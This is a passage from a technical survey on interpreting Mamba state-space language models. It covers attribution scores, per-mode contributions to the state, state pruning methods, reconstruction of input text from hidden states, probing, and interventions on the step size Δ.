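| Attribution from hidden attention | 1.190 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |
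| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |

The recurrence rule matters most, which is surprising because it ignores every effect a token has through Δ, B and C. Those effects may still be important. A gradient describes only tiny changes, and the exponentials in the recurrence may make it a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey in repetitive text and checked whether the most relevant tokens were the ones in the passkey. For an instruction-tuned Mamba 2.8B, they generally were. This check can show when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

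### Separate shares for selection and memory

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, do give credit for changes in Δ, B and C. They explain the difference between a model's score for an image and its score for a reference image, such as random noise. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, they split the change in the product evenly:

```
share of a = (a − a_ref) · (b + b_ref) / 2
share of b = (b − b_ref) · (a + a_ref) / 2
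```

Suppose a decay factor is 0.9 for the reference and 0.5 for the image, while the old state is 1 for the reference and 2 for the image. Their product rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The decay factor's share of this change is −0.6 and the state's is 0.7, which add up to 0.1. A similar rule covers the write, which is a product of three factors.

The shares fall into three groups: selection (Δ, B and C), content that passes through the state, and content that bypasses the state through the D term. Memory is the part of the relevance that the model reads out at least one step after it enters the state. It overlaps with the first two groups, so adding it to them would count it twice.

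The image experiments with MambaLIFT used VMamba, a model that scans each picture in four directions. The versions tested have one mode per channel and no output gate. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger one. When pixels were blurred instead, MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared. The choice of reference also matters, since maps made with a black reference and maps made with an average-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

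### Controllability

In control theory, controllability is the ability to steer a system's state through its inputs. *X-VMamba* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses this idea to score image patches. Mabrok and Zafari first measured how much each patch contributes to the final state, but the high scores clustered in the corners of the image, where the scans begin and end. They regard this clustering as an artefact because the classifier averages the outputs at all positions and doesn't use the final state directly.

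Their Jacobian score therefore adds up a token's absolute weights in its own output and all later ones. In the three-token example, summing each column gives 2.45, 0.16 and 0.5. The sum suits a classifier that averages its outputs. In a language model, it gives early tokens higher scores simply because more outputs follow them, and it doesn't show which token mattered for a particular prediction.

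The score holds Ā, B̄ and C fixed, so it is not the full derivative, despite its name. Unlike the formula, the printed algorithm adds the later weights before taking the absolute value, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in two later outputs count as 0 instead of 1.

The second score, based on a quantity called the Gramian, is faster to compute. For each mode it is

```
C_j² · B_j² / (1 − Ā_j²)
```

Every quantity in the formula comes from token j. The formula assumes that the decay factor at token j applies to all later tokens, which is true for S4 but not for Mamba. If the next token resets the state, token j's score stays the same even though its contribution is gone.

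Mabrok and Zafari describe controllability as "faithful by construction". They applied the Jacobian score to mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells, and found that the heat maps become more concentrated in deeper layers. This concentration doesn't establish that the highlighted patches drove the diagnosis.

### Would the score change if the model's use of a token changed?

A model can stop using an earlier token because a later one resets the state, because the read map at the output does not pick it up, or because the output gate closes. A token can also affect the output without contributing any content, by changing how the layer treats other tokens. The table shows which scores change in each case.

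| Score | Later reset | Read map misses it | Gate closes | Token acts only through Δ, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | yes | no | no | no |
| Hidden attention | yes | yes | no | no |
| Extended matrix of Zimerman and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LaTIM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MambaLRP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MambaLIFT | yes | yes | no gate in tested models | yes |
| X-VMamba, Jacobian | yes | yes | no | no |
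| X-VMamba, Gramian | no | no | no | no |

Even a score that responds in every case may not predict the size or direction of the effect. Kakati and Puhan tested this by resetting one mechanism in one block to its value for the reference image and recording how far the class score dropped. They then calculated the rank correlation between these drops and MambaLIFT's shares.

| Share | Noise reference | Average colour | Blur |
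|---|---|---|---|
| Content through the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Content through the D term | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The shares for selection and memory, which matter most for reading what a model keeps, were useless as predictors. With noise references, memory accounted for 30 percent of the score difference across the whole network, but removing the memory everywhere raised the class score by 29 percent of that difference.

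The shares matched the measured effects almost exactly when the image and the reference were nearly identical, so the mismatch comes from larger changes, not from an error in the arithmetic. In the example above, the decay factor's share is −0.6, but restoring it to 0.9 while the state stays at 2 changes the product by 0.8. The shares divide the interaction effect between the two factors, whereas restoring either factor removes all of that effect.

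Removing whole tokens or pixels gives better evidence of which inputs a model uses, and MambaLRP and MambaLIFT both rank inputs well on that test. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with recordings of where people looked. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because a model can classify an image correctly from details that people ignore.

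Another method is to change the hidden attention weights directly. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) set entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. However, a single entry is rarely a token's only route to the output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tried to block one token's path to a later position in Mamba 2.8B by subtracting the token's contribution, but the model could often still refer to that token.

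## Measuring which parts of the state a model uses

A token's hidden attention weight in Mamba-1 is a sum of 16 products, one per mode. Summing one mode's products across tokens gives that mode's share of the channel's output. Bhattacharya uses these shares to calculate what a layer would lose if any given set of modes were removed.

### The contribution of each mode

At token t, mode n of channel c contributes

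```
z(t,n) = C(t,n) · h(t,c,n)
```

and the channel's output, leaving out the D term, is the sum of its 16 contributions. Because A is diagonal, no mode's value depends on the other modes in the channel. Deleting some of them leaves the rest unchanged, so the error at each token is exactly the sum of the deleted contributions.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and recompute each layer's hidden state at every token.
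2. Multiply each mode by its entry in the read map to get its contributions.
3. For every pair of modes in a channel, multiply their contributions at each token and add up the products over the passage. The result is a 16 × 16 table called a Gram matrix.
4. To find the squared error from deleting a set of modes, add up the entries whose row and column both belong to that set.

Suppose a channel has two modes and the passage has two tokens.

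| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Mode 2 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The product of the two modes is 3 × (−2) + 2 × (−1) = −8, so the Gram matrix is

```
 13   −8
 −8    5
```

Deleting mode 1 gives an error of 13 and deleting mode 2 gives an error of 5, but deleting both gives an error of only 13 + 5 − 8 − 8 = 2. The modes mostly cancel each other, so deleting either one alone causes more error than deleting both. Adding their individual scores would give 18. If the channel had a third mode contributing 0 and 3, deleting the two modes with the lowest individual scores would remove modes 2 and 3 and give an error of 8, although deleting modes 1 and 2 would still give an error of only 2.

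The matrix gives the error for any of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 modes without running the model again. Bhattacharya checked the reconstructed outputs against the reference code and also compared the predicted error with the error after actually deleting the modes. Over 4,464 configurations, the median relative difference between the two errors was 5 × 10⁻⁷.

This precision applies only within one layer. A deletion changes the input to every later layer, so finding its effect on the model's predictions still requires running the pruned model. In Mamba-2, the sum is also exact only up to the normalisation before the final projection, because normalising makes each channel's result depend on all the others.

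### The important modes differ between passages

Bhattacharya compared the error from keeping the same 8 of the 16 modes for every passage with the error from choosing 8 separately for each passage. The gap ratio is the per-passage error divided by the fixed-set error, and it is close to 1 if the same modes matter in every passage. In the most affected layers, choosing modes per passage roughly halved the error. Bhattacharya calls this change in which modes matter between passages "migration".

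In Mamba-130M, the affected layers are 14 to 17, while many other layers use nearly the same modes for every text. Layers 16 and 17 also stood out in DeciMamba and in the reading-time study. Layers 14 to 17 spread their output over effectively five to eight modes, compared with about two for layers at either end of the network. In the larger Mamba-1 models and Falcon-Mamba, the affected layers are scattered through the early and middle parts of the network. In Mamba-2 they occur at all depths.

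Most of the change between passages is in the slow modes. Bhattacharya sorted modes by time constant and measured how consistently each one ranked among the most important. A mode that does so in a share p of passages has an instability score of 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if it always or never ranks there and 1 if it does so half the time. The score was about 0.3 for fast modes and 0.78 for the slowest tenth, which is what a mode would score if it ranked there in 27 or 73 percent of passages. Slow modes also contributed the most, with a median energy (the sum of squared contributions) more than ten times that of fast ones.

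A slow mode accumulates writes over many tokens, so its contents depend heavily on the passage. A list of long-memory channels therefore shows which channels could retain old information, but not which of them affect the output on a new text. The passages were 1,024 tokens long, too short to show how modes with time constants of several thousand tokens behave.

### Freezing B, C and Δ

Three quantities change with the token and could cause the migration. Bhattacharya replaced each in turn with its average over the corpus, recalculated the contributions, and measured the gap ratio again.

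| | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B frozen | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C frozen | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ frozen | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The values are medians over the affected band for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2. With B frozen, nearly the same modes matter in every passage, while freezing Δ changes almost nothing.

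This follows from the update equation, in which each mode receives Δ × B × x. All 16 modes in a channel share the same Δ and x, so doubling Δ doubles what every mode receives. B has a separate entry for each mode, so it can send a token mostly to one of them. Δ can separate the modes only through their decay rates, and it can't do this in Mamba-2, where all the modes in a head share one rate. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) points out that decay in a Mamba-2 head changes the size of the state but not its direction.

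Δ still has an indirect influence, because a token with a large Δ writes strongly to the modes that its own B selects and so counts for more in the state. Freezing Δ removes this influence too, and doing so hardly changed the gap ratio, so the effect on these passages must have been small. But Yarden and colleagues found that changing Δ alone can make retrieval succeed or fail, so Δ still matters for what the model remembers.

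Freezing B also changes the size of the output, which might have distorted the ratio. Bhattacharya rescaled the output to its original energy, and the ratio rose only from 0.964 to 0.968. When Bhattacharya froze C and Δ and let only B vary, the ratio was 0.87. Bhattacharya takes this as evidence that B is largely sufficient to produce the migration, but 0.87 is only about a third of the way from 0.96 to 0.70. The fuller effect requires B and C to vary together.

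All of this comes from a single-author study. The code is public, and all the experiments took about one day on one graphics processor, so repeating them would take little computing time.

### Deleting half the state

Bhattacharya also deleted modes from whole models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The unpruned Mamba-130M had a perplexity of 12.38.

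| How the modes were chosen | 8 of 16 kept | 4 of 16 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Largest energy in the same passage | 11.84 | 14.2 |
| Largest energy in other texts (fixed) | 14.16 | 19.8 |
| Largest mean Δ | 52.5 | about 5,000 |
| Random | 127 | about 91,000 |

In the first row, half the state predicts better than all of it. This result is an upper bound on what choosing modes by passage could achieve, because the method processes the whole passage to select the modes that contributed most, then uses them to predict the same passage. The selection therefore depends on words that a model generating text wouldn't have yet.

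Choosing modes from the first 512 tokens and scoring only the next 512 avoids the leak. The unpruned model scored 10.37, the fixed selection 12.19 and the first-half selection 11.69. Selecting from the full passage gave 10.14, so the first-half selection achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed selection. In the 790M model, it achieved 18 percent. Pruning did not beat the unpruned version of either model when the modes were chosen without the scored text.

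Knowing the type of text helped even less. Using one fixed set of modes per domain captured only 2 to 6 percent of the gain, even though a classifier could tell which of three domains a passage came from with 99.7 percent accuracy using only the energies of a layer's modes. The important modes change within a passage, over a few hundred tokens.

The damage also depended on the task. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on the wider context. Keeping only a fixed half of the modes reduced the 790M model's LAMBADA accuracy from 63 to 41 percent. It had almost no effect on PIQA and ARC-Easy, two sets of short multiple-choice questions.

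### Ranking by step size: PerfMamba

The poor result for Δ is relevant to the pruning method in *PerfMamba* (Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues, 2025), which measures a state's activity by its mean Δ and removes the least active states. In tests on Mamba-2 130M, removing up to 30 percent of the states reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percent, while removing between 30 and 70 percent reduced it by an average of 12.2 percent. With 90 percent removed, the model ran up to 1.14 times faster and used up to 11.5 percent less memory.

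The method assumes that each mode has its own Δ, but in Mamba-2 all 128 modes in a head share one. Asif and colleagues split the 128 modes into one cluster per head, although every head has all 128 and 128 isn't divisible by the 130M model's 24 heads. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) points out that a score based on Δ can rank heads but can't identify redundant modes within a head.

Mean Δ is a questionable measure of importance, even for ranking heads. A head with a small Δ changes slowly and may hold the oldest information in the layer. Removing the heads with the smallest Δ could erase long-term memory first, depending on those heads' values of A.

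The tests that Asif and colleagues used would probably not have revealed such a loss. They included PIQA and ARC-Easy, where Bhattacharya found that half the state hardly mattered. On a third test, OpenBookQA, the unpruned model got 22 percent right, which is no better than guessing among the four possible answers. Its accuracy stayed near that level however much they pruned, but pruning could hardly have lowered it. Asif and colleagues also compared their method only with the unpruned model, and not with removing states at random, which would have shown whether Δ helped to choose the states to remove.

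### Ranking by effect on the output: GHOST

Menezes and Kyrillidis score each mode in Mamba-2 by how much it is likely to change the output. At every token, they square the mode's value and multiply it by the square of its entry in C. They then add up the results over a calibration text and over all channels in the heads that share C:

```
score(n) = sum over tokens and channels of h(t,c,n)² · C(t,n)²
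```

The published formula also averages over texts, heads and channels and takes a square root, but neither step changes the ranking. The score doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of a mode's values. It equals the squared error at the recurrence's output when that mode alone is deleted, so it corresponds to a diagonal entry of Bhattacharya's matrix.

AI-OWLS's *Half the state. One perplexity point. Zero gradients* (2026), the research group's own summary, equates minimising this score with minimising the expected error. That is true when deleting one mode but not several, because the score leaves out the products between modes. In the two-mode example, the score gives an error of 18 for deleting both modes, but the actual error is 2.

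Despite this, the score works far better than the size of the weights that produce B and C. Deleting half the state of Mamba-2 1.3B raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23 with GHOST, to 17.77 with random deletion, and to 29.34 with a ranking by weight size. According to AI-OWLS, the correlation between weight size and measured activity across the model's modes was −0.19, so large weights don't indicate that the model uses a mode.

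Menezes and Kyrillidis also tested each part of the score separately. With half the state deleted, perplexity was 14.56 using the squared state alone and 16.16 using the squared read map alone. With 90 percent deleted, perplexity rose to 2,158 using the squared state alone, compared with 25.07 using the combined score. A large state value can matter very little if the read map rarely reads it.

Tuo and Wang (2025), in *SparseSSM*, score modes without using the read map. For Mamba-1, they multiply the sum of a mode's squared values by the square of its learned parameter, log(−A). A mode with A = −1 therefore scores zero whatever values it holds, because log(1) = 0. Their pruning sets low-scoring parameters to zero, which in the standard code gives the mode a decay rate of A = −1 and leaves it running. They pruned half of these parameters with no loss on most of their multiple-choice tests,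 but this doesn't show that the model can do without half its modes.

Bhattacharya ran the released GHOST code on two Mamba-2 models, pruning half the state. On the 130M model, perplexity was 12.30 unpruned, 13.98 with GHOST and 13.58 with the fixed energy ranking. Calibrating GHOST on the same texts as the fixed ranking lowered its perplexity only to 13.86. Bhattacharya also found that the released code prunes nothing, without warning, when the fast Mamba kernels are installed, because its hooks never fire. Counting the zeros in the pruned model quickly reveals this.

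### Directions instead of modes in Mamba-2

A deeper problem with scoring Mamba-2 one mode at a time is that the choice of modes is arbitrary. All the modes in a head decay at the same rate, so any invertible mixture of them would work equally well. Suppose a head always writes the same value to two modes and always reads the difference between them. If both modes hold 5 and the read entries are 1 and −1, each mode gets a GHOST score of 25 per token, but the output is zero because the head writes only to the sum of the two modes and never reads that sum.

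In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) look for directions that a layer both writes and reads strongly. They average the product of each pair of entries in B over 4,096 tokens, do the same for C, and combine the two tables of averages to rank directions across the 128 modes. Keeping the 64 highest-ranked directions in every layer raised perplexity by an average of 0.8 across five models, compared with 1.6 for GHOST. Varying the number kept per layer, with the same total, reduced the increase to 0.3.

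Shang and colleagues also found that a single direction dominates the state of most heads and recurs across texts. In a typical head, it held 87 to 93 percent of the state's energy and nearly matched the direction of the average write. They describe it as a running mean, which summarises the context but doesn't preserve which value belongs to which key. A plot of the state's norm would mostly show this mean, and a stored fact would barely change it.

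The directions kept in the compressed models are hard to interpret individually. Repeating the calculation on other texts rotated some directions by up to 90 degrees, although the compressed models performed about equally well. Before assigning a meaning to a direction, a researcher should check that it reappears with different calibration texts.

In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) measure memory use without choosing directions in the state. They take the hidden attention matrix and keep only the weights that connect inputs before position i to outputs from i onwards. The rank of this block, the number of independent patterns in it, is a lower bound on how many numbers the layer must carry past that position. For one Mamba-1 channel, the rank can't exceed 16. Rescaling or mixing the modes leaves the weights unchanged, so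 the measure doesn't depend on how training arranged the state.

Rounding errors can make the rank misleading, so Parnichkun and colleagues either count the singular values (the strengths of the patterns) above a cutoff or calculate an effective number from how evenly they are spread. In small attention and linear-attention models, this number correlated with accuracy on recall tasks. It measures how much of the state a layer uses, but doesn't identify which part is used or what information that part holds.

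### When perplexity misses a loss of memory

A pruned model can lose specific facts while its perplexity stays almost normal. According to AI-OWLS, deleting half the state with GHOST lowered the 1.3B model's LAMBADA accuracy by 14 points but raised its perplexity by only about one point.

Shang and colleagues measured the difference directly by hiding a five-digit passkey in 512 tokens of text. They compressed the state of Mamba-2 130M to a quarter of its size, kept that total fixed, and varied how much of it went to three layers. With 64 directions in each of those layers, the model recalled 8 percent of passkeys and had a perplexity of 29.20. With 112 in each, it recalled 52 percent, while perplexity fell by only 2 percent, to 28.67.

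They had found the three layers, 4, 10 and 14, by compressing one layer at a time to eight directions. Compressing layer 4 alone reduced recall by 67 percentage points, while compressing any layer outside the three reduced it by at most 5. In the same kind of test on LAMBADA, with the other layers at half their state, layers 19 and 20 appeared important instead. The parts of the state that appear important therefore depend on the task, and a ranking based on ordinary text can miss the layers a model needs for exact recall.

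## Reconstructing the input from the hidden state

Even when a mode retains 90 percent of what a token wrote, it may be impossible to tell which token it was, because later tokens add to the same number. To recover the write, a decoder has to separate it from those additions.

### Two tokens in one number

Suppose a mode starts at zero and the first token writes 2.0. The second token multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 1.2, so the mode holds 0.9 × 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.0. Writes of 1.0 and 2.1, or of 3.0 and 0.3, would also give 3.0. The mode retains 90 percent of the first write in all three cases, but the final value doesn't show what the first token wrote.

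A second mode can help. If it receives the same writes but retains only 50 percent of the first write, it holds 2.2. The two modes differ by 0.8, which is 0.4 times the first write, so the first write was 2.0. If the second mode retained 89 percent instead, it would hold 2.98, and an error of 0.01 in either mode's value would change the answer by 1.0. Modes with similar decay rates therefore help little. In a Mamba-2 head, where all modes share one decay factor, only differences between the tokens' write maps can separate the writes. The calculation also requires the retention factors, which the final state doesn't include.

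Mamba-130M's full hidden state is large enough to store 256 tokens, so its size doesn't explain a decoder's failure to reconstruct them. The state holds 589,824 numbers across 24 layers, while 256 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary of about 50,000 carry only about 4,000 bits. The model may instead have written too little about some tokens or written them in ways that overlap, or the decoder may be inadequate.

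### Rebuilding text with a trained decoder

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues built an auto-encoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input and a decoder rebuilds it. The encoder was a pretrained Mamba with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and frozen weights. It read a text and passed on the final hidden state of every layer, along with the convolution state, which stores the last four inputs to each layer's short convolution. The decoder began as a copy of the same pretrained model, and they trained it to reproduce the original text, starting from the encoder's final states instead of zeros.

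They trained a separate decoder for each model size and each of seven text lengths from 4 to 256 tokens, using text from the Pile, which Mamba was also trained on. They scored reconstructions by F1, based on the tokens shared with the original text. On held-out text, the 130M model scored 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on long texts.

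The score at 4 tokens is weak evidence about the hidden state. In the lowest layer, the convolution state contains a projection of each of the last four tokens, so a decoder could rebuild a four-token text even if the hidden state were empty. It could rebuild the last four tokens of a longer text in the same way. Blanking the convolution state before decoding would show what the hidden state contributes.

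### What the reconstructions leave out

To find out which tokens go missing, Hossain and colleagues calculated an omission rate:

```
omission rate = 1 − (count in the reconstruction / count in the original)
```

On news articles joined into stretches of 256 tokens, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, at 50.8 percent with the 130M model and 22.7 percent with the 1.4B model. Organisations had the highest rate of any kind of name, at 35.8 and 12.3 percent. With the 130M model, the rate for organisations was significantly higher than the rates for places and miscellaneous names, but not significantly higher than the rate for people.

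The type of text also mattered. These are the 130M model's scores at 256 tokens:

| Text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

At 4 tokens, the two dialects were 0.1 points apart. Incorrectly reconstructed numbers typically differed from the original in most of their characters.

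Hossain and colleagues suggest that the model forgets what was rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", occurred about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. But rarity doesn't fully explain the ranking of omission rates. Each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times on average and each distinct noun only 30 times, yet the 1.4B model's reconstructions omitted punctuation significantly more often than nouns. Hossain and colleagues couldn't test the explanation for dialect because they had no tagger that could identify the relevant words in the training data.

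### Lost from the state or lost in decoding

The decoder is itself a language model, so it can often supply "the" in the right place without information from the hidden state, but it can't predict "57" that way.

Suppose a decoder gets 60 of 100 determiners and 2 of 100 numbers right when it starts from a blank state, and 95 determiners and 50 numbers right when it starts from the real state. The state contributed 48 numbers and only 35 determiners, even though the omission rates, 50 percent for numbers and 5 percent for determiners, suggest that it holds determiners far better. Hossain and colleagues also found more omissions in texts with higher perplexity. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a decoder needs more information from the state to rebuild a text that it can't predict.

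Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the two contributions separately. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it until a frozen language model predicted the text correctly. Their "token gain" is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it. With Mamba 1.4B, one vector was enough to predict 512 tokens from a book with 99 percent accuracy, but the token gain was only about 349. For random words, which the model can't predict from its knowledge of language, the text length and the token gain were almost equal, at 288 and 283.

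The random-word result also shows what a pretrained state can carry. The short convolutions across 48 layers reach back at most 144 tokens in total, so beyond that distance the vector's information must have travelled through the hidden state. However, Kuratov and colleagues optimised a separate vector for each text, using up to 5,000 steps, so ordinary reading may fill the state much less efficiently.

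Some of the auto-encoder's failures clearly come from the decoder. In one test, the input was one token repeated 4 to 256 times. The reconstruction almost always contained the right token, but for inputs of 8 or more tokens it usually continued to the 300-token limit. Each decoder had trained on texts of one fixed length, so it could have learned to stop at that length without using the state. The 790M model also beat the 1.4B model at 64 and 256 tokens, although the larger model has a larger state.

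Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions. They argue that these errors can't be decisive because their method reproduces known results, such as worse recall of longer texts. But a weak decoder would also do worse on longer texts. Training a new decoder on random numbers, with the encoder still frozen, would be a better test. If the new decoder recovered the numbers, the state must have contained them. Repeating the study with an untrained encoder, the same control that a plot of Δ needs, would show how much the pattern of omissions depends on pretraining.

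A more capable decoder can make the problem worse. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied language models that describe another model's internal values in words. They taught the describing model facts about invented people, then gave it internal values from a transformer that had never learned those facts. It still answered correctly 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and the type of fact. Guessing probably explains some of this, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers, but the facts can't have come from the transformer.

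*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting probe scores, recommends comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simpler information already predicts. For the auto-encoder, a natural floor is the same decoder's score when it starts from the state of an unrelated text.

### Which end of the text suffers more

The omission rate only compares counts, so it can't show where in a text the losses occur. If the reconstruction swaps a "12" near the start of the original with a "15" near the end, both numbers have an omission rate of zero.

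Hossain and colleagues therefore counted errors at each position separately, but their paper contradicts itself about the result. Its text describes the plot of these errors as showing the sixfold disadvantage for early tokens mentioned earlier, while the plot's caption says that later positions have more errors.

Comparing tokens by position can also add errors towards the end of the text, even if the state retained all of it equally well. If the decoder skips the second token and gets all the others right, every later token is one place too early, and the comparison marks nearly all of them wrong. Aligning the reconstruction with the original before counting errors would avoid this.

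### Decoding a belief instead of the text

A model may not need to retain the text if it retains what the text implies. Suppose a hidden process is in state P or state Q and has a 90 percent chance of staying in its current state at each step. It emits the symbol x with probability 0.8 in P and 0.2 in Q. An observer who starts with even odds and sees x puts the probability of P at 0.80. Allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 0.74, and seeing another x raises it to 0.92. The observer can then forget the earlier symbols, because this probability predicts the next symbol as well as the full sequence would. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) calls this probability distribution over the process's hidden states the belief state, and uses "belief-state geometry" for the set of all belief states that can arise.

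In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a nine-layer Mamba on processes with five hidden states, using a new random process for every sequence. The entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by 0.024 bits on average. Its final-layer vectors formed five clusters, one for each hidden state of the process. A linear probe predicted the entropy of the exact belief from these vectors with an R² of 0.40, up from 0.025 in the first layer.

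This is good evidence that the model tracks beliefs, but it doesn't show that the recurrent state holds them, because final-layer vectors also include information from the convolution, the D term and the residual stream. The paper also gives the training target as the current hidden state in one place and the next symbol in another. If the target was the hidden state, five clusters in the last layer are unsurprising, because the output has to distinguish five answers.

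An R² of 0.40 for entropy is hard to interpret too. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to either P or Q, and it peaks in between, so a linear probe could miss it even if the vectors encoded the probabilities perfectly. Predicting the probabilities directly avoids this problem. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does so for a language model trained on text with an eight-state hidden variable. The R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model trained on the same eight states that hadn't learned the transitions between them. Most of a high score can therefore come from recognising the current state from recent text.

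### A failed decoder does not prove absence

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, trained probes on the final hidden state of Mamba-130M. One probe, trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The vectors they extracted from different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Wagh and Singh concluded that the state had collapsed to a nearly constant value.

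Hossain and colleagues rebuilt much of a 128-token text from the states of the same model, which would be impossible if those states were nearly constant. One difference is that Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 modes of each channel before training the probe. If two modes hold 5 and −5 for one sentence and 3 and −3 for another, both averages are zero. Their probe also normalised each sentence's vector separately, which doesn't remove a large component that all sentences share. Subtracting the average vector across sentences would have removed it. In their own results, a probe on the same averaged state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0 percent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50, which doesn't fit a constant input.

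The choice of labels can also make a probe fail. *How High Is 0.6?* discusses a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with only 76 to 79 percent accuracy. A linear probe reached 99 percent when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty".

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used a decoder that needs no labels. They measured how small changes to a layer's state affect the final residual stream, averaged this over 1,000 texts, and used the average to translate a state into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. For Mamba-1 2.8B, after a list of 80 words, the number of earlier words in the top five was 0.3 when they decoded a sparse selection of layers and 7.5 when they decoded 63 of the 64. A different way of counting gave 18.7, but none of these figures measures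 how many words the model remembers.

In another test, Mamba-2 2.7B had to give the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. It correctly answered 5, but "May" never appeared among the top 100 words decoded from its state. The model may have stored the month in a form that the decoder can't detect, or it may have computed the answer without keeping "May" in its state.

### A successful decoder does not prove use

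A decoder can find information that the model never uses, so after probing the state in the phone-book task, Yarden and colleagues ran interventions.

Wang and Reid tested whether the model uses the concepts they had decoded by editing those concepts. They could decode unstated intermediate concepts better from Mamba-2's state than from its residual stream on all six kinds of task. For a prompt asking what borders the US state that contains the Space Needle, "Seattle" ranked first in a middle layer's state from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. But when they replaced one such concept with another in both the state and the residual stream, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in only 7 of 90 trials. This is partly because the model had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly.

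A stronger edit worked far better when the model only had to name the new concept, which appeared in the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. On questions that required a further step, the same edit often made models name the concept instead of answering. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the right answer is "Isaac". An answer of "Newton" shows that the edit affected the output, but not that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

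A failed edit doesn't prove that a concept is unused either, because the edit may put the model in a condition that never arises in normal reading. In Mamba-3, the stronger edit produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials when Wang and Reid changed only the state, and in none when they also changed the residual stream.

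## Testing a reading by changing the step size

Each block computes Δ from the same vector that supplies B, C and the output gate, so anything that vector encodes about a token can affect Δ. The peaks in Δ at sentence starts in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, for example, could mean that a layer clears its state for a new sentence, or only that Δ responds to the preceding full stop. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change only Δ and see whether the output changes.

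A method's success doesn't show that its interpretation of Δ is correct either. DeciMamba treats a large Δ as a sign that a token is important, while MambaExtend scales Δ down because its total on long inputs exceeds the totals seen in training. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) observes that studies of this kind typically report a failure, propose a cause and show that a matching fix helps. But the proposed causes differ so much that the real ones remain unclear.

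### What an intervention on Δ changes

Researchers have used three kinds of intervention:

- Patching replaces Δ at chosen tokens with the values from another run. The model really does produce these values, though in a different context.
- Scaling multiplies Δ at chosen tokens by a constant. It needs no second run, but it can create values that the model never produces.
- Zeroing the write sets B̄ to zero and leaves the decay in place, as the reading-time researchers did for whole layers. Setting Δ itself to zero is different because, as Horbatko notes, it also stops the decay.

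Patching and scaling change decay and writing together. If Δ′ is the new step size at token t and nothing earlier has changed, the update equation gives the exact change in a mode:

```
h'_t − h_t = [exp(Δ'A) − exp(ΔA)] · h_(t-1)  +  (Δ' − Δ) · B_t x_t
```

The term with h_(t−1) is the change in what remains from older tokens, and the term with x_t is the change in what the current token adds to the state. With A = −1, raising Δ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the share of the old state that remains from 90 to 61 percent and makes the current token's contribution five times as large.

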